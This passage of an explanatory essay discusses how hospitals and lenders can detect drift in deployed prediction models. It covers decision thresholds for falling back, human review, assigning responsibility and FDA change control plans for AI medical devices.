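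The hospital should score the protected cases separately for missed sepsis, false alarms and each group it watches, because an attack or a labeling error may affect only one of them. It also has to keep the answers up to date. Suppose one reference case is a feverish child whose illness was mild under the old strain. Once the new strain is spreading, a candidate that correctly predicts danger for that child would be marked wrong. Before the test, a doctor should decide which old answers still apply, because afterward it is tempting to discard the cases the candidate got wrong.

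## When to fall back or call in a person

The checks before retraining can take days or weeks, and patients keep arriving in the meantime. The hospital has to decide much sooner whether to keep using the current model, often based on a single alarm that may be false.

### How sure the hospital needs to be

Let p be the probability that the drift is dangerous, L the loss if the model keeps running through dangerous drift, and C the cost of using the fallback. If the hospital keeps the model, its expected loss is p × L. If it falls back, it pays C whether or not the danger was real. It should therefore fall back if

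p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

Suppose dangerous drift would raise the sepsis model's error rate from 10% to 24% for a week. With 700 patients, that means about 100 extra errors. The fallback is a simple rule that makes 5 more errors a week than the model does when it works well. Measured again in wrong outputs, L is 100 and C is 5, so the hospital should fall back once the probability of dangerous drift exceeds 5%.

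How much an alarm raises that probability depends on the base rate, which is how often dangerous drift occurs. Suppose drift is dangerous in 1% of weeks, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 weeks, it would raise 90 alarms in the 100 dangerous weeks and 495 in the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

The hospital should still fall back after an alarm, because the 15% probability of danger is three times the threshold. Keeping the model would mean an average loss of 15 units, compared with 5 for falling back. In a week without an alarm, the probability of danger is about 0.1%, so the hospital should keep the model.

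The table gives the average weekly cost of several policies, counting both missed danger and unnecessary fallbacks.

| Policy | Average cost per week |
|---|---|
| Never fall back | 1.00 |
| Always use the fallback | 5.00 |
| Fall back after every alarm | 0.39 |
| Staff ignore half of the alarms | 0.70 |
| Stricter monitor: catches 80%, 1% false alarms | 0.29 |

The fourth row shows the effect of alarm fatigue. Staff who have seen five false alarms for every real one may stop responding, and the hospital then loses much of the monitor's benefit. The stricter monitor misses twice as many dangerous weeks, but it is the cheapest option in the table even without fatigue. It also makes fatigue less likely, because 45% of its alarms are real. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends monitoring alert volume and override rates alongside accuracy,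 which would show whether staff are ignoring the alarms.

The result depends on numbers the hospital can only estimate. If dangerous drift would do 30 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold would be 17%, and a single alarm from the original monitor would no longer justify the fallback.

The false-alarm rate is also easy to underestimate, because it must include alarms about benign drift. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, MMD raised an alarm on 83% of batches with benign drift. If the hospital has benign drift in one safe week out of five and MMD performs as it did in the benchmark, only about 4% of MMD's alarms would point to danger, just below the threshold. For CALD with TabICL, the figure would be 7%.

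### Why retraining needs stronger evidence

Retraining causes the hospital a loss of 40 units. If it would prevent the same loss of 100 units, it is worthwhile only when the probability of danger exceeds 40%. If it repairs only half of all dangerous drifts, the threshold rises to 80%. Both thresholds would be lower if the danger lasted for months. But once the fallback is running, most of the loss has stopped, so the hospital gains little by retraining before it knows the cause.

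A fallback also leads to a smaller loss if the hospital can end it early. If staff need one day to establish that an alarm was false, the loss is 0.7 units instead of 5. A mistaken retrain results in the full loss of 40 units and may leave the hospital with a worse model. The hospital can reverse the switch to the fallback, but not the harm to a patient whose sepsis the simple rule misses, so C has to include such cases.

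Medical guidance draws the same distinction. The *PRIME 2.0* checklist for AI in heart imaging asks developers to look for the precise cause of a decline before they refine a model. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) accepts temporary suspension when safety is threatened but treats retraining as an option only after an investigation. Practice can differ from this guidance. One specialist in clinical data systems, interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), described retraining as the first thing to try when a model's predictions drift past their thresholds.

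### Choosing a fallback

The rule so far assumes that the fallback works equally well in dangerous weeks. If the drift also damages the fallback and causes a loss of R, the hospital should fall back only if

p > C / (L − R)

With R at 60, the threshold rises from 5% to 12.5%, so a 15% alarm barely justifies the switch. With R at 70, the same alarm no longer justifies switching. If R is as large as L, falling back can't help. R depends on what has changed and on the kind of fallback.

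| Fallback | Suitable when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | A recent update caused the harm | The patients, the disease or the data feed has changed |
| Simple rule | It avoids the affected inputs | Its own inputs or assumptions no longer hold |
| Abstaining on some cases | The overseer knows which cases are affected and people can take them over | The model is confidently wrong, or there are too many cases to review |
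| Full stop | Staff can do the work without the model | Staff have come to rely on it |

When the laboratory switches its lactate units, an earlier version of the sepsis model fails too, because it also expects the old units. A rule based on temperature, pulse and blood pressure would keep working. The same rule could be dangerous for the new strain, because it would apply pre-strain standards to a feverish child's readings. In that case, the hospital should have the model abstain on children and ask doctors to assess them. The model can keep running for the other 95% of patients, since turning it off for them would only take away useful alerts.

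Doctors must have time to assess the patients for whom the model abstains. If each assessment takes 15 minutes, the five children admitted each day need 75 minutes of a doctor's time. Withholding the model's output for the 30% of patients about whom it is least confident would instead require seven and a half hours a day. That rule would also select the wrong patients after the unit switch, because the faulty readings make the model more confident.

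Shutting the model off keeps it from doing harm, but can also put patients at risk. If nurses have stopped checking for early signs of sepsis because the software does it, nobody may be looking for them when it is shut off. The hospital can find this out in advance, rather than guess at C and R, by running its fallbacks on past patients and practicing a shutdown on one ward.

### What a reviewer can add

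In the scheme of Sadeghian and colleagues, the model would stay in use during a week-long review. If the probability of danger is 15%, the expected loss from waiting is 15 units, compared with a loss of 5 units from a week on the fallback. The hospital should therefore switch to the fallback before starting the review.

A reviewer helps most by supplying correct answers. Suppose a doctor establishes the diagnoses of 50 recent patients, and the model's true error rate is either the usual 10% or a dangerous 24%. Before the review, the probability of danger is 15%. If the model got 12 of the 50 wrong, that probability rises to 91%. If it got six or fewer wrong, the probability falls to 2% or less, and the hospital can switch the model back on. Seven errors leave it at 5.5%, which is just high enough that the hospital should stay on the fallback and review more patients. The hospital admits 50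 patients in half a day, but the review will take longer if the diagnoses take two weeks.

The model should keep running during the fallback, with its outputs hidden from doctors, so that its predictions can be compared with the new diagnoses. This comparison is fairer than usual because the model's alerts no longer lead to treatment that prevents the predicted sepsis.

People may also know about causes that don't appear in the data. A laboratory manager can quickly say that the units changed on Monday, and a pediatrician may have heard from colleagues about severe cases in the next town. This knowledge can justify a fallback without a statistical alarm, because a 6% suspicion is enough under the rule above.

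Human reviewers who see a model's answer tend to trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias. Yousef and colleagues describe a study in which AI assistance made pathologists more accurate overall, but some of them dropped a correct diagnosis of invasive cancer that they had made without it. Reviewers should therefore record their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

A single clinician may also miss a pattern. One expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues imagined a tool that works badly for a small group of patients. Several nurses might each notice one failure, months apart, and take it for a one-off. Staff need a shared place to report such cases and someone to compare the reports.

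### Who is responsible

A reviewer who finds a problem also needs the authority to act on it. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work on AI in healthcare, including doctors, computer scientists, specialists in clinical data systems, and experts in law and policy. Nearly all could describe how models decline, but the researchers found no structured, well-resourced plan for maintaining them, even at large academic hospitals.

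One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. At the hypothetical hospital, an error that went unnoticed for that long would affect about 18,000 patients.

When asked who should monitor the models, respondents tended to name somebody else. A machine-learning researcher thought that overseeing deployment was not a researcher's role and that hospital IT teams were too burdened with old software to do it. Another computer scientist agreed that IT departments were too busy keeping existing systems running. That leaves monitoring to the doctor who uses the model. A legal expert compared this to a soccer team taking everyone except the goalkeeper off the field. Staff turnover makes the problem worse, because the engineers who know a model best often leave for better-paid jobs.

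Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum and argue that it is partly strategic, since an institution that doesn't measure a model's failures may avoid liability for them. The interviews are better evidence that the vacuum exists than that it is strategic. The 21 interviewees, recruited partly through personal contacts, work with these systems and can describe how duties are divided, but their accounts can't establish why institutions behave as they do or how common the problem is.

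The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found similar uncertainty in a larger inquiry, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, with an emphasis on generative AI. It lists detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for triggering a review or a correction.

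Practitioners also described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Some said it was unclear what to measure or what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Others asked who should monitor, who should repair the damage, and who has the power to act on a finding. Rao and colleagues collected these concerns to guide future research and didn't try to resolve them. Their report is good evidence that practitioners lack guidance, but it doesn't measure how often this causes harm.

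Under US rules, a certified hospital laboratory must appoint a director who is responsible for the quality of its tests, including tests developed and approved elsewhere. An expert in the interview study proposed the same arrangement for AI. Yousef and colleagues similarly want a named clinical owner and a named technical owner to approve a system before launch.

Because the threshold for falling back is low, pausing a model should require less authority than resuming it. A doctor on the night shift should be able to pause the sepsis alerts without asking anyone, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. Resuming them should require approval from both named owners, because by then the hospital has had a reason to doubt the model.

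### Warning and stop thresholds

If the owners set the limits in advance, they don't have to argue about them during an emergency. For pathology, Yousef and colleagues recommend a warning threshold that starts an investigation and a stop threshold that can suspend the system. They give no universal numbers because the right limits depend on the task, and they acknowledge that nobody has formally validated their framework.

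The invented hospital might set its warning threshold at its existing tolerance, a 15% error rate, and its stop threshold at 20%. Dolin and colleagues express both kinds of limit as statistical tests. One checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance since deployment, and the other checks whether it is now below a fixed minimum. They call monitoring statistically valid if its error rates are known, its assumptions are stated and it can be reproduced. They propose testing performance only after another test has found a change in the data. This saves effort, but if that first test misses a change, the performance test is not run.

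Both performance tests treat the model as acceptable unless the data provide strong evidence that it isn't. Suppose the hospital checks 100 diagnosed patients and finds 24 errors. If the true error rate were exactly 20%, chance would produce at least that many errors about one time in five, so the test doesn't reject the model and the alerts continue. Dolin and colleagues suggest that their test against the tolerance can demonstrate sustained performance, but a model can pass that test even if its performance has declined.

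For a stop rule, the hospital could reverse the burden of proof and let the model run only while the data show that its error rate is below 20%. At 95% confidence, a model checked on 200 diagnosed patients passes if it makes at most 30 errors. A model with a 10% error rate passes about 99% of the time, so the rule causes few unnecessary stops. With 100 patients, the limit is 13 errors, and the same model fails about one check in eight.

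Afdideh and colleagues give a full set of numerical limits in their sepsis demonstration of AEGIS. The initial model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases, a share called its sensitivity. AEGIS rejects any retrained model with a sensitivity below 65%. It sends a model to clinical review if the model's sensitivity is below 66% or more than 1.5 percentage points below the initial model's.

In the demonstration, AEGIS sent a retrained model with a sensitivity of 70.2% to clinical review, then approved the next one even though its sensitivity was only 69.7%. It did so because the model in use had just failed on a batch of 100 extremely distorted records, which set off a separate alarm that the system treats as a reason to deploy a replacement sooner. That makes sense if the replacement handles the new conditions better, but its sensitivity was measured on a fixed set of older, undistorted patient records,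 which can't show whether it does. A fallback and a review would have been safer.

AEGIS also raises an alarm when its drift score exceeds 0.9. The score is apparently the share of 34 monitored inputs that have changed significantly. When the researchers compared patients from two real hospitals, the score never came near 0.9, even with 1,000 patients per batch. A lower limit of 0.3 caught all batches of 500 from the other hospital but only 11% of batches of 200, so the invented hospital would need about five days of admissions to rely on that limit. Afdideh and colleagues call all of these limits illustrative and say that the limits for a real product must come from a formal risk analysis.

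A threshold also needs a deadline for the response. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an automatic alert if PSI exceeds 0.25 or if accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups. Data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts would then decide what to do at monthly or quarterly meetings. That schedule suits slow drift, but if the sepsis model's error rate jumped to 24%, waiting a month for the meeting would allow about 420 extra errors.

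### Linking alarms to responses without correct answers

Lenders may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, so they can't base a stop rule on recent errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposed combining several monitors that work without known outcomes and choosing a response based on the level of severity and the type of decision. The lender would have people review more applications, switch to a more cautious lending policy, convene a committee or return to an earlier model. Each alert would report which monitors had gone off and recommend a response, because an alert without guidance mainly produces alarm fatigue.

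Solozobov tested the monitors on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 scored loans from the next ten years. Four monitors tracked the model's inputs, scores, uncertainty and confidence. Each monitor that passed its threshold added a fixed weight to a total between 0 and 1.

Even without the artificial drift that Solozobov added, the total reached the "critical" level in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. From 2012 onward, all four monitors were over their thresholds, so the total could not rise further. Adding strong noise to the inputs changed the total in only one of the ten years. The uncertainty monitor was over its threshold every year, so it did not help distinguish one year from another.

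A lender following this plan would have spent eight years at the highest response level, with no earlier model to return to. Solozobov describes the experiment as a stress test, since a real lender would have replaced the model and updated the reference. Borrowers and lending standards did change a great deal over the decade. But the paper doesn't report whether the model's predictions got worse, so readers can't tell which critical alerts were justified.

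Solozobov also reversed the correct answers for up to 25% of the loans without changing the inputs. The monitors' readings did not change at all, as expected from the limits of such methods, so Solozobov recommends regular audits against correct answers to catch such changes.

Graded responses are still a good idea because a small rise in suspicion can justify extra review without justifying a rollback. But the lender would have to base the levels of response on the probability and severity of harm, and the number of monitors that have gone off doesn't measure either.

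### Changes approved in advance

In medicine, the manufacturer often can't repair a model as soon as it knows how, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission for significant changes to a medical device. A 2022 law created an alternative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if the FDA authorizes the plan, later make the planned changes without a new submission.

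The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the update procedures should also cover monitoring in real use, including what triggers a response, how often to check, and how to roll a change back. A manufacturer writing such a plan has to think about retraining and rollback before drift makes either urgent.

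*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The developers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training and checked that it was no worse than the old version in any of the subgroups they examined.

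Few manufacturers have such a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, the methods, an assessment of the effects, and a way to notify users. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers haven't been identified. Some devices may not need a plan because their makers don't intend to update them, but drift can still affect those devices.

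The usual safety reports are a poor substitute for monitoring. An analysis of 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, found that drift can't be reported there because it doesn't count as an adverse event. Recalls give a partial picture at best. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 authorized devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorization. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, but the figures don't separate out the errors caused by drift.

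A change control plan can't cover everything that drift may require. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan doesn't permit autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The European Union may adopt similar plans for medical devices, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says they would cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee at submission.

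In the hospital example, the manufacturer could plan ahead for yearly retraining on recent patients, and perhaps for a change of laboratory units, but hardly for the new strain. If the repair needs a new input, such as a test for the strain, the manufacturer may have to go back to the FDA, and doctors may have to assess the children themselves for months. The hospital should include that whole period when it estimates the cost of its fallback, and make sure it has enough doctors to sustain the fallback for that long.
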